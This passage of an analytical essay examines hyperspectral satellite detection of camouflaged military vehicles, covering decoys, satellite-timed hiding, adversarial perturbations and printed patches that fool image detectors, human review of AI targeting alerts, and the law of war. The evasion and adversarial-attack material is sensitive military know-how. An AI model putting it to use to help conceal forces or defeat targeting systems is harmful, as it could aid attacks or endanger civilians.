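*Spectral Camouflage Characteristics and Recognition Ability of Targets* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) compared four camouflage suits with grass. Up to 680 nanometres, the suits' spectra were almost the same as the grass's. Between 680 and 801 nanometres, three suits reflected more than grass and one reflected less, and the differences were clearer still in the near infrared. But much of the difference was in brightness. Just past 680 nanometres, one measure of the gap in reflectance was two to seven times as large as in visible light, while the angle between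 the suit's spectrum and the grass's changed little for three of the four suits. A detector that uses only the shape of the raw spectrum, such as the spectral angle mapper, would gain little from those bands.

Paint was harder to detect. Zhao and colleagues also tested paint on board and on steel plates, and they could not recognise dark green paint on either surface in visible or near-infrared light. On the board, military green paint stood out in the near infrared, and light desert paint stood out in both ranges. They concluded that near-infrared spectra were of little use for identifying camouflage paint. Haze and mixed pixels would make the comparison even harder from a satellite.

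### Camouflaged vehicles from a drone

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection*, used a drone with three kinds of camera to look for vehicles under coatings and nets. One camera recorded 25 bands between 665 and 960 nanometres, a range that includes the red edge. Another recorded heat, and the third measured polarisation, the direction in which light waves vibrate, which can help separate manufactured surfaces from natural ones. Separate software searched each image, and a final step looked for agreement between the results. Wang and colleagues argue that camouflage cannot suppress all three kinds of clue at once.

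The system reached a mean average precision of 82.7% on five types of camouflaged vehicle. This figure is the average precision averaged over the types, not the share of vehicles it found. It is a good result for small targets, which covered 0.014% to 0.031% of the image. But in an image the size of the spectral camera's, that is roughly 310 to 680 pixels, while a tank in a satellite image with 10 m pixels covers parts of at most four pixels.

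Camouflage can also hide a vehicle's type without hiding the vehicle. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) uses a test set of 303 web photographs of military vehicles under branches, nets or multispectral camouflage, mostly close-ups from the ground. The vehicles are generally easy to see, but similar types are hard to tell apart. An officer ordered to attack only one type of tank would have the same difficulty.

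Hyperspectral examples are scarcer. In *HyperCOD*, Bai, Xu and colleagues (2026) present 350 hyperspectral images of camouflaged objects as the first challenging benchmark of its kind, and say the lack of one had badly held back the field.

### Matching more of the spectrum

Camouflage can hide a vehicle from a satellite without matching foliage perfectly. By the matched filter's formula, a detector set to allow one false alarm per 10,000 pixels finds 90% of targets that fill a quarter of a pixel if their spectra are about 20 standard deviations from the background. If a better coating halves that distance, the detector finds only about 11% of them. A drone close enough for the vehicle to fill whole pixels would still find nearly all such vehicles, so a coating that defeats a satellite may be useless against a drone.

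Saab, a Swedish defence company that sells camouflage nets, concedes in *Emerging solutions to beat the hyperspectral threat* that a hyperspectral sensor may pick out the plastic in a net that would fool a sensor with five to ten bands. Its present answer is to cover the net with fresh local vegetation, which soldiers must replace daily because dead plants have a different spectrum from living ones. For the longer term, it mentions nets made from plant materials, which wear out faster, and coatings that AI would help design to match a particular kind of foliage. Saab has a commercial interest in both the threat and the countermeasures, and it gives no measurements of either.

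According to Army Technology, Australia said in 2020 that its defence scientists were building a database of hyperspectral images to help develop new camouflage.

A coating that matches pine needles will not match a beech wood or a ploughed field, so a coated vehicle may become easier to find when it moves to different surroundings. Searchers have a similar difficulty because, as CSIS notes, hyperspectral analysis depends on a large library of signatures, which has to cover leaves in various states of health, camouflage patterns and countermeasures. Each new coating leaves part of that library out of date until somebody measures the coating.

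### Real paint on a false tank

A spectrum describes an object's outer surface. If an army paints its decoys with the same paint as its tanks, a detector can identify the paint correctly and still mistake a decoy for a tank. Covering both with mud or tarpaulins would also make them look alike.

Saab also suggests putting up poor nets that sensors detect easily, to draw the enemy's attention away from the real equipment. The better the enemy's sensor is at finding plastic netting, the better this works.

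Radar should do better against a plastic decoy, because plastic and steel return different echoes. In June 2026, ICEYE, a Finnish company that operates radar satellites, took part in a test with the Danish Armed Forces that included metal decoys designed to imitate the echo of real equipment. ICEYE's *What Danish military training revealed about SAR and decoys* says that telling decoys from real targets requires good images, repeated passes from different angles and well-trained recognition software. This vendor's account quotes a Danish general who was impressed, but it does not say how many decoys the satellites caught or how many real vehicles the software mistook for decoys. The test also gave the Danish forces data for improving their own concealment.

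### Hiding until the satellite has gone

Satellite orbits are predictable, and a satellite in low orbit is above the horizon for roughly ten minutes at a time. Many satellites that photograph in sunlight cross a given latitude at about the same local time on every pass. A unit that knows when a satellite is due can put decoys in the open or drive its vehicles into a barn beforehand. The barn only has to hide them for a few minutes, whereas a camouflage net has to work all day.

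Vehicles that hide whenever a satellite passes over lose more time as the number of satellites grows. Kuva Space alone plans to launch 100, according to Saab. If 20 satellites passed over in daylight and vehicles had to stay under cover for 15 minutes each time, the vehicles would lose five hours of the day, even if the satellites detected nothing. Hiding units also may not know whose images their opponent buys or which way a satellite is pointing. A search found no published tests of this tactic against hyperspectral satellites, so how often it would work is a guess.

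### Attacks on image data

A neural network adds up many small pieces of evidence. Someone who knows the network can slightly change thousands of pixel values, each in the direction that lowers the network's score for a target. Together these changes lower the score a lot, although a person looking at the image may notice nothing. Random changes mostly cancel out. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example.

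In *Anti-Hyperspectral Anomaly Detection*, Lin, Young and Benediktsson (2026) claim the first method for hiding objects from hyperspectral anomaly detectors. They add a calculated signal to the image. They report that a single signal, designed without knowing which detector the other side would use, defeated almost all the standard detectors they tried. The signal still worked when it was somewhat misaligned with the image. Ordinary noise was far less effective. In one example, noise half as strong as the image's own signal had very little effect on a common detector.

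That is a serious weakness in the detectors, but the result concerns changes to image data. To exploit it in the field, an army would have to change the light reaching an enemy satellite, band by band and pixel by pixel, or break into the system that handles the images. An intruder who got into that system might do more damage by deleting the alerts.

### Printed patterns

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that someone can lay on or beside a real object. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) tested patches against software that finds cars in ordinary aerial photographs. Patches pasted digitally into the images reduced the detector's mean average precision from 56% to between 6% and 11%. Random patterns of the same size reduced it to between 20% and 40%, so some of the fall came from covering part of the scene.

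Printed patches were less effective, reducing the detector's confidence that it was looking at a vehicle to between 20% and 75% of its normal level in images taken from 40 to 60 m up. Lower confidence does not always mean that the detector misses the car. Patches around the car did best on one measure in digital tests, but patches on the roof generally did better outdoors, perhaps because they stay in view and move with the car. Woo and Lee assumed the attacker knew everything about the detector, and they tested one fairly old detector design and three cars.

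The heading of their table of outdoor results cites *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021), so the two papers may not be independent evidence. Du and colleagues call such attacks a realistic threat, though they found that the effect depends on light, weather, season and distance.

Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), mostly from the RAND Corporation, reached the opposite conclusion in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*. They filmed a Jeep in the Californian desert from a drone, mostly at 400 feet (about 120 m), amid glare and dust. They found printed patches "entirely ineffective" against the four versions of a detector they tested. They caution that they tested only some of the possible conditions and judged part of the results by eye. They also ask whether a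 patch works any better than an ordinary sheet thrown over the vehicle.

The height probably explains part of the disagreement, and it makes printed patterns much less likely to work against a hyperspectral satellite. Woo and Lee's roof patch covered about one square metre, or 1% of a 10 m pixel, so the satellite would record only a slight change of colour and none of the pattern. To fool the classifier from the ground, an army would need to change the spectrum of the whole vehicle, which camouflage makers are already trying to do.

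### The striped trucks of 2026

Pictures appeared in June 2026 of Russian military trucks with bold white markings over their dark green paint. TWZ's *Russian trucks get dazzle paint to throw off AI enabled drones* describes Ural and KAMAZ trucks in two patterns, one of roughly straight stripes and one of swirling leaf shapes, which continued over the wheels and tyres. RFE/RL reported that Ukraine had stepped up its drone attacks on supply vehicles as far as 200 km behind the front, on roads that civilians also use.

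Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that recognition software learns to connect colours, patterns and textures with labels, so stripes missing from its training images will affect how well it works. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, says much the same in the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), but he does not expect the stripes to work for long. According to RFE/RL's Georgian service, Radio Tavisupleba, he told RFE/RL that a person can easily spot the painted trucks and that developers can retrain the software on thousands of pictures of them. The Russians can then change the pattern and start the cycle again. They may already have done so, since later photographs show a truck with wavy black and white markings.

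An analyst at the British think tank RUSI said in its *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) that the effect of the stripes depends largely on the quality of the sensors and software and on whether the drone also has a thermal camera. None of these accounts compares how often drones hit striped and plain trucks. Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology initiative, said that Russian forces keep trying new camouflage and that Ukraine keeps adapting, but would not give details.

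A hyperspectral satellite would blend a truck's green and white stripes together. If the truck filled 20% of a pixel and white paint covered half the truck, green paint would fill only 10% of the pixel, half as much as with an all-green truck. A search for green paint would therefore have less to detect. But white paint is unusual in a green field, so an anomaly detector might find the striped truck more easily than an all-green one.

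Retraining can also lead software to mistake civilian vehicles for military ones. De Cubber warned that software trained on military buses should not start recognising school buses. A drone taught to ignore paint and identify trucks by shape may also pick out civilian trucks of the same make. According to Brave1, a person always authorises the strike. That person could catch such a mistake if they have a clear enough picture and time to look at it.

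### Errors that an enemy chooses

Ordinary false alarms occur wherever something happens to resemble the target, whereas an enemy using decoys decides how many errors there will be and where. Most decoys probably stand in fields, where a strike wastes a missile, but an enemy could also put one next to an occupied house.

In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) argues that deception should now target the whole automated chain of sensing and classification as well as the enemy commander. Maurin, who founded a company that makes decoys, says he is proposing the effect on automated classifiers and has not observed it. He has stronger evidence from the air war, where Russia sends unarmed drones among its armed ones, with a lens that gives them a similar radar echo. Each decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs several hundred thousand dollars or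 more. He also notes that software trained on confirmed examples can learn to recognise a known decoy.

In the million-pixel example with 20 real targets, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 and a second sensor gave a list on which 76% of the entries were real. Suppose the enemy adds 40 decoys with genuine paint, and the first detector flags 90% of them, as it does real tanks:

| Decoys | Real targets left | Ordinary false alarms left | Decoys left | Precision |
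|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 5 | 0 | 76% |
| 40, and the second sensor rejects 95% of those flagged | 16 | 5 | 2 | 70% |
| 40, and the second sensor treats them like tanks | 16 | 5 | 32 | 30% |

Both detectors still distinguish tanks from ordinary ground as well as before. A headquarters that relied on last month's precision would have no warning that most of the detections on its list were now false.

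An officer's mistakes may be linked in the same way. Suppose 20 decoys of one design reach the list, and the officer has an even chance of recognising each. If the judgements were independent, the chance of approving all 20 would be about one in a million. But the decoys have the same shape and paint, so an officer who mistakes the first for a tank will probably mistake the others too. If every judgement matched the first, the officer would approve all 20 half the time. A second officer looking at the same pictures would add little protection.

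Shared errors can help the searching side, because exposing one decoy can expose the rest. Staff could group alerts with similar spectra and fly a drone low over one object in each group before striking any of the objects. A rule requiring human approval of each strike does not by itself require this check, and a commander who relies on limits set in advance could also order it.

Camouflage and decoys can also be more effective together. A commander who suspects that camouflage is hiding tanks may lower the detector's threshold to find them, which makes a mediocre decoy more likely to pass as a tank.

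## What a human reviewer can check, and in how much time

Supporters of human approval assume that the officer who approves a strike will notice when the software is wrong, while opponents assume that the officer won't, or will take too long. Recent experiments suggest that soldiers don't automatically accept what a machine proposes. But in the experiments that measured their mistakes, the soldiers could look at the aircraft or person in question, and an officer with a spectral alert can't look at the tank. A few minutes of review hardly matter after hours of waiting for a satellite, but they matter a good deal when a drone is following a moving lorry or the list of alerts is long.

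### A score, a curve and a highlighted pixel

An alert from a hyperspectral detector might consist of a position, a score and the pixel's spectrum, plotted next to the library signature it matched. The software can add a picture of the surroundings made from three of the bands. If the pixels are 10 m wide, a tank appears in that picture as one or a few discoloured squares.

The officer gains little by comparing the two curves, because the score already measures the match more thoroughly than anyone could by eye. If haze has distorted the spectrum, the plot is distorted too.

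The curve may not even resemble paint. When a tank fills a quarter of a pixel, the other three-quarters of the pixel is grass, so the plot looks like slightly odd grass. The software can subtract the grass and scale up the remainder, but it has to guess what the grass in that pixel was like. If it uses the average background $\boldsymbol\mu$ when the true background was $\mathbf{b}$, the mixing model (without noise) gives a recovered signature of

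$$\hat{\mathbf{s}} = \frac{\mathbf{x} - (1-a)\boldsymbol\mu}{a} = \mathbf{s} + \frac{1-a}{a}(\mathbf{b} - \boldsymbol\mu)$$

The error in the background is multiplied by $(1-a)/a$, where $a$ is the fraction of the pixel that the tank fills. This factor is 3 for a tank that fills a quarter of the pixel and about 36 for a tank in a 30 m pixel.

Pixel A from the two-band example has a reflectance of (0.235, 0.37). Subtracting three-quarters of the average background leaves (0.085, 0.07). Dividing by 0.25, the correct fraction of the pixel filled by the target, gives an estimated target reflectance of (0.34, 0.28). The target's actual reflectance was (0.30, 0.20), so the estimate for the second band is 40% too high, even though the ground in that pixel was less than 7% brighter than average. If an officer saw a poor match here, the subtraction error would be the cause, and a good match could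 be luck.

An experienced analyst can learn more from the pixel's surroundings. If the pixel lies on a barn roof or in a scrapyard, or if it also raised an alert last month, it probably doesn't show a tank that arrived this morning. To check this, the analyst needs a map, older images and time to open them, but not the spectrum.

### What a review does to the list

The detector that finds 18 of 20 targets in a million pixels, at the cost of 100 false alarms, gives the officer 118 alerts, 15% of them real. A review improves the list only if the officer passes real targets more often than false ones. In terms of odds, the calculation is

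$$\frac{\text{real}}{\text{false}}\ \text{after review} = \frac{\text{real}}{\text{false}}\ \text{before review} \times \frac{\text{share of real alerts passed}}{\text{share of false alerts passed}}$$

With some assumed rates, the list comes out as follows:

| What the reviewer does | Real alerts left | False alerts left | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 18 | 100 | 15% |
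| Rejects half of all alerts at random | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| Passes 95% of real ones, rejects 50% of false ones | 17 | 50 | 25% |
| Passes 95% of real ones, rejects 90% of false ones | 17 | 10 | 63% |
| Passes 95% of real ones, rejects 99% of false ones | 17 | 1 | 94% |

The reviewer in the fourth row rejects nine out of ten false alerts, but more than a third of the approved strikes would still hit the wrong target. For nine strikes in ten to hit the right target, the reviewer would have to reject about 98% of the false alerts.

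The officer in the second row refuses half of the software's proposals, so can't be accused of rubber-stamping. This reduces the number of wrong strikes only because there are fewer strikes, and each one is as likely to be wrong as before. A high refusal rate is therefore poor evidence of good review, and so are experiments that measure only how often people refuse.

### What would make the check informative

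A reviewer can check a detection against a sharper image. At 0.3 m per pixel, a tank covers about 270 pixels, enough to show its outline and perhaps its gun. A thermal image can show whether the engine is warm, and radar responds to metal. These images help because their errors tend to have different causes from errors in the spectrum.

Knowing the detector's error rate also helps a reviewer interpret an image. Suppose the sharper image shows a green object the size of a vehicle, and such objects turn up ten times as often at real alerts as at false ones. On the list where 15% of the alerts are real, the image raises the chance that the alert is real to 64%. With the looser threshold that produced 1,000 false alarms, only 1.8% of the alerts are real, and the same image raises the chance to 15%. An officer who doesn't know the list's error rate can't tell these cases apart, because the images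 look the same.

The officer may also need to see some of what the software left out. War on the Rocks (2026) argues that a commander has nothing to compare if the system has already discarded the alternatives. It distinguishes this problem from ordinary automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets but gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. The article attributes the problem to institutions that value speed and apparent certainty over deliberation, and argues that better software is unlikely to solve it.

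An armed force could reduce the problem with little effort by adding some pixels from just below the threshold to each list. It could also slip in alerts whose answers it already knows, which would let it measure the two rates in the table for each reviewer instead of assuming them.

### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, where people reject a program's advice even though the evidence favours relying on it. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn studied both in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own side or the enemy.

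After five practice rounds, each person had ten real rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds to answer and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, the person then received a recommendation and could keep or change their answer. The recommendation was said to come from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. The researchers randomised all of this, including whether the recommendation was correct.

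People changed 23% of the answers on which they received advice. This is not a rate of automation bias, because some of the advice was right. They also had little skill at the task, and people who can barely do a task are often sensible to take advice. In untimed practice rounds, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5, and guessing would give 2.5.

With AI advice, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with somewhat more, then fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. People also changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds hid more of the aircraft and also put people under pressure, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of haste.

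In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. It measures mistakes only in the easier rounds, where the visible features were enough to determine the answer.

When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to it an estimated 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and the public 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%). Anyone who had already chosen the wrong answer could not switch to it, so the rate among people whose first answer was right was somewhat higher. The cadets were also much better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against the public's 52%. The estimates adjust for this, but cadets differ from other students in many ways besides training. Kahn and colleagues think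 military education helped but acknowledge that they can't prove it.

Kahn and colleagues also report that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias among the cadets, at 44% of rounds against 4%. The 44% figure is probably misleading. It comes from 516 rounds, which is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice (236 cadets with five easy rounds each, four-ninths of them with advice, gives about 524). The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. A cadet who kept a right answer after the AI confirmed it would then count as having rejected good advice. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer.

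For a designer, the most useful result is that cadets paid attention to testing. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser, whether a person or a program, was described as well tested, and in 4.6% when it was not. The description made almost no difference to the comparison group. Cadets, at least, might make good use of a detector's error rate if they were told it.

The experiment is a poor model for spectral alerts in one important respect, because an officer who has only a score and a curve can never check the alert. In the easy rounds, a cadet could compare the aircraft with a guide and see that the advice was wrong. In the hard rounds, a distinguishing feature was completely hidden, and Kahn and colleagues left those rounds out of their count of mistakes because nobody could have checked the advice.

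The design also could not test for errors of omission, in which people overlook something because the software failed to flag it. Such errors leave two of the 20 tanks off the list.

Accurate software may also make reviewers worse at catching its errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. If 97% of the alerts on a list are real, only about one in 33 is false, and an officer may stop looking for false ones. If only 15% are real, the officer sees false alerts often enough to remember that the detector makes mistakes.

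### Soldiers asked to approve a strike

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, comes closer to a real targeting decision. The researchers built a replica of a military targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Features that explained the AI's recommendation reduced the aversion. Schneier's post *AI for Military Support* (2026) reprints the paper's abstract.

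*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes what appears to be the same work, which Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, did with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system. The gap disappeared when participants received more detail. Shereshevsky found no evidence of automation bias in this setting, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

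This counts against the claim that soldiers will approve whatever an AI suggests, but it does not show that they can tell good suggestions from bad ones. A person who approves fewer AI proposals may be like the reviewer who rejects half of all alerts at random. The result on explanations is ambiguous for the same reason. Extra detail is useful if it helps an officer separate real targets from false ones, but a plotted spectrum might look like an explanation and raise the approval rate while adding almost no information beyond the score.

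*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports an Australian experiment that measured right and wrong decisions. In it, 81 trainee officers acted as gunners with a remotely controlled weapon. Each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger carrying either a weapon or something harmless approached friendly soldiers. Some clips had labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. The trainees were under orders to fire only if they positively identified hostile intent.

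The labels, right or wrong, made no statistically significant difference. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The participants also knew that the labels might be wrong, and Dobos and colleagues suggest that some may have ignored them for that reason.

The trainees' difficulty identifying objects by eye was a bigger problem. In one series of clips, the person carried a rifle or a camera. If the published coefficients come from an ordinary logit model, they imply that trainees made the right decision about 93% of the time with the rifle but only about 29% with the camera, even in the sharper version of the video, which means they shot most of the people holding cameras. In another series, where the person held a gun or a phone, they were right about 95% of the time with either object.

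Some of the camera clips included a correct label, but it made no measurable difference. This is a problem for both sides of the approval dispute. These reviewers were not deferring to a machine, yet they still approved many wrong shots. Their performance seems to have depended mostly on what the picture looked like.

### Patriot missiles and the Lavender lists

Experiments leave out the reviewer's organisation, which can discourage checking. In 2003, Patriot air defence missiles were involved in two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the system's automated tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. The machine's error set off a chain of human and technical failures, and established practice favoured the automated settings. A sceptical crew member would have had to go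 against that practice as well as the display.

People can also make the opposite mistake and overrule a system that is right. Kahn and colleagues write that when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own wrong judgement. Both cases involved radar and incoming aircraft, with far less time to decide than a reviewer would have for a parked tank.

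The best-known claim about hurried approval concerns Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza that analyses intelligence records about people, not images. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published accounts by Israeli intelligence officers. One source, in the extract carried by Longreads (2024), said that staff often acted as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male. They reportedly knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. Fortune (2024) noted that the sources were unnamed and that the magazine could not verify their accounts.

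The Israeli military rejects this description. It told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, as quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). In a statement, it also called the claim that AI selects targets autonomously completely false. A spokesman quoted in GPS Daily's *Israel defends using AI database Lavender of alleged Hamas targets* said that analysts must examine each target independently, and that both an intelligence officer and a field commander must approve it.

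The two accounts disagree more about what approval involved than about who approved the strikes, since two people can sign for a target in 20 seconds or in two hours. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of seconds per target were probably incorrect. They cite later Washington Post reporting and conclude that the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence commanders required before a strike. According to an NZ Herald article, Lavender gives each person a percentage score for how likely they are to belong to a militant group, and reports to senior leaders did not indicate how the intelligence was derived, for instance whether it came from human analysts.

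If the 20-second account is accurate, what reviewers checked was a worse problem than how quickly they checked it. Checking that a target is male removes only the women whom the system listed by mistake. If most of the wrongly listed people were men, the check would have missed most of them even if it had taken ten minutes. In the later account, the commander who sets the required score makes the decision, and an officer reviewing one name cannot correct a badly chosen score.

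The reports from the 2026 Iran war are mainly about speed. Kahn and colleagues, relying on a Bloomberg article, write that US Central Command used the Maven system extensively and that information reached senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. They call this a key part of how the United States attacked thousands of targets in a short time. They don't give an error rate for the target lists or say how long anyone spent on a target, so readers can't tell from their account whether the officers' review worked.

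### Where the time goes

The time from a vehicle's arrival to a strike on it includes several steps besides approval. The table compares three situations. All the figures are assumptions, chosen to be plausible and easy to change.

| Step (minutes, all assumed) | One satellite pass a day | Frequent passes, drone nearby | Drone already watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the satellite | 720 | 18 | 0 |
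| Send the data down | 30 | 5 | 0 |
| Process it | 60 | 5 | 1 |
| Confirm with another sensor | 180 | 10 | 1 |
| Approve the strike | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Weapon flight | 20 | 10 | 3 |
| **Total** | **1,020** | **58** | **15** |
| Approval's share | 1% | 17% | 67% |

If a satellite passes once a day and a vehicle arrives at a random time, the next pass comes an average of 12 hours later. Twenty satellites spread evenly over 12 hours of daylight would pass every 36 minutes, which makes the average delay 18 minutes. With one pass a day, it would make no practical difference if the officer took half an hour instead of ten minutes. Nor would the two and a half minutes that the Chinese Air Target Agent System saved on its port analysis.

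What a delay costs depends on how long the target stays. Suppose a vehicle is equally likely to leave at any moment and stays for an average of $S$ minutes. The chance that it is still there $t$ minutes after arriving is

$$P = e^{-t/S}$$

In the table's first column, a vehicle that stays for a day on average is still there when the weapon arrives 49.2% of the time, compared with 49.6% without the approval step. A vehicle that stays for only an hour on average will almost certainly have gone with or without that step, so the satellite is the wrong sensor for targeting it.

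For a vehicle that stays an average of an hour, dropping human approval raises the chance that it is still there from 38% to 45% in the middle column and from 78% to 92% in the last. A lorry moving at 40 km/h is a harder case, because it travels nearly 7 km during a ten-minute review and may have entered a village by then. The speed argument is strong in these cases, but the hyperspectral satellite plays no part in the case of the moving lorry.

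Commanders can recover some of the lost time without dropping human approval. A drone can keep watching the target while the officer decides, and show whether a bus has pulled up since the last picture. Commanders can also launch the weapon before the decision and turn it back if the officer refuses. Both methods need a working radio link, so neither helps much when the signal is jammed.

The slowest approvals on record were delayed mostly by high-level sign-off and repeated reviews, not by the time one person needs to examine a picture. David Deptula told Air & Space Forces Magazine that early in the Afghan war, the four-star general who ran Central Command had to approve every bomb. An officer Beckett interviewed about the war against Islamic State complained that different bodies repeated the same intelligence review, weapon choice and collateral damage estimate. Removing the repetition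 would have saved far more time than removing the last human check.

Confirmation can also be slow because surveillance aircraft are scarce. The officers Beckett interviewed who had worked on operations in Syria agreed that there were too few, and one recalled generals having to settle disputes over who got them. In a shortage like that, the second sensor that would make a review informative may arrive late or not at all. An officer under pressure to decide quickly would then be approving strikes based on the spectrum alone.

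### A queue of 118 alerts

The time budget covers a single target, but the officer has a whole list to review. One officer who spends ten minutes on each of 118 alerts needs almost 20 hours, so the last target waits longer for the officer than it did for the daily satellite. At 20 seconds each, the whole list takes 39 minutes.

Suppose the 20-second check rejects half of the false alerts, the ten-minute check rejects 90%, and both pass 95% of the real ones. The ten-minute check then prevents 40 more wrong strikes for about 19 extra hours of work, or just under half an hour of an officer's time per wrong strike prevented. That seems worthwhile even for a commander who cares only about saving missiles, provided the officers are available. Ten of them would finish the list in about two hours.

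Using a second sensor before the officer's review also saves the officer time. If the sensor looks at all 118 places first, about 21 alerts remain at the rates assumed earlier. One officer can then spend ten minutes on each, with a better picture to look at, and finish in three and a half hours.

More satellites lengthen the queue again. If 20 passes a day each produced a list like this one, there would be about 2,360 alerts. Reviewing each for ten minutes would require about 16 officers on duty at all times, or about three if a second sensor checked the alerts first. But many of the alerts would be repeats from the previous pass, which software could merge.

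Armed forces may not want to employ those officers. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven and 20 people, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000. Most of the reduction in staff may have come from automating searches and message-passing, which machines do well. But if the number of targets stays the same, each remaining person is responsible for about 100 times as many, and has less time for each unless the software does everything except the judgement.

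Shereshevsky worries about the number of targets even if every one of them is lawful. He contrasts a traditional process that finds 100 targets a year with an AI system that could produce 50 a day. Armed forces have often left lawful targets alone because they lacked the capacity to attack them all, and software removes that limit. At ten minutes per target, careful reviewers could check all 50 properly in a little over eight hours of work a day, and still approve more than 18,000 strikes a year.

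## Whether the law requires individual approval, and who answers for an error

No law of war now in force requires a person to approve each strike. The main rules on attacks, in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, set out what an attacker must find out, weigh and avoid. Lawyers disagree about how close to the strike a person must make these judgments. The disagreement matters less for a day-old spectral alert from beside a farm, because an attack on that evidence alone would almost certainly be unlawful under either view.

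### The rules and the states they bind

More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but the United States, Israel, India and Turkey have not. Those four still have to obey customary law, the rules that states generally follow because they accept them as law. In 2005 the ICRC published a study of custom with numbered rules. The United States criticised the study's methods, though it accepts distinction, proportionality and precautions as binding on everyone. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) matches most of the protocol's rules on attacks to rules in that study:

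| Rule | Protocol articles | Binding as custom? | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | 48, 51, 52 | Yes (Rules 1 and 7) | Attack only combatants, civilians who are taking part in the fighting, and military objectives |
| Proportionality | 51, 57 | Yes (Rule 14) | Do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive for the expected military advantage |
| Precautions | 57 | Yes (Rules 15–21) | Verify the target, limit civilian harm, warn if possible, cancel if the facts change |
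| Doubt | 50, 52 | Disputed in part | Presume that a person, or an object normally in civilian use, is civilian |
| Weapons review | 36 | Disputed | Determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all uses |

An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A working enemy tank normally meets both conditions, while a burnt-out one meets neither.

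The rule on doubt is the hardest to apply to a detector. According to the ICRC, an attacker in doubt must always assess whether there are enough indications to justify an attack, and the protocol adds a presumption that protects houses, schools and other objects that normally serve civilians. But an officer looking at a highlighted pixel does not know whether the presumption applies, because the pixel could show a barn or a tank. The protocol doesn't specify how much doubt triggers the presumption. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the matching presumption for people applies only if substantial doubt remains after an assessment. The Pentagon long denied that customary law included any such presumption, then revised its *Law of War Manual* in 2023 to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available indicates otherwise.

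### A day-old alert beside a farm

Suppose the strictest detector in the million-pixel example flagged military paint beside a farm in a satellite image yesterday. Its alerts are correct 64% of the time.

The tank may have left. If such vehicles stay for a day on average and are equally likely to leave at any moment, the chance that one is still there a day later is 37%, so the chance that the attacker would find a tank beside the farm is

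$$0.64 \times e^{-1} \approx 0.24$$

If tanks stay for a week on average, the result is 55%.

The 64% may also be wrong for farms, because it is an average over the whole list and farms have tractors, metal roofs and perhaps an old army lorry that could cause false alarms. If 30 of every 100 alerts are beside farms, and half of the 36 false alarms are among them, only 12 of the 30 farm alerts are real, a precision of 40%. A day's delay reduces that to about 15%.

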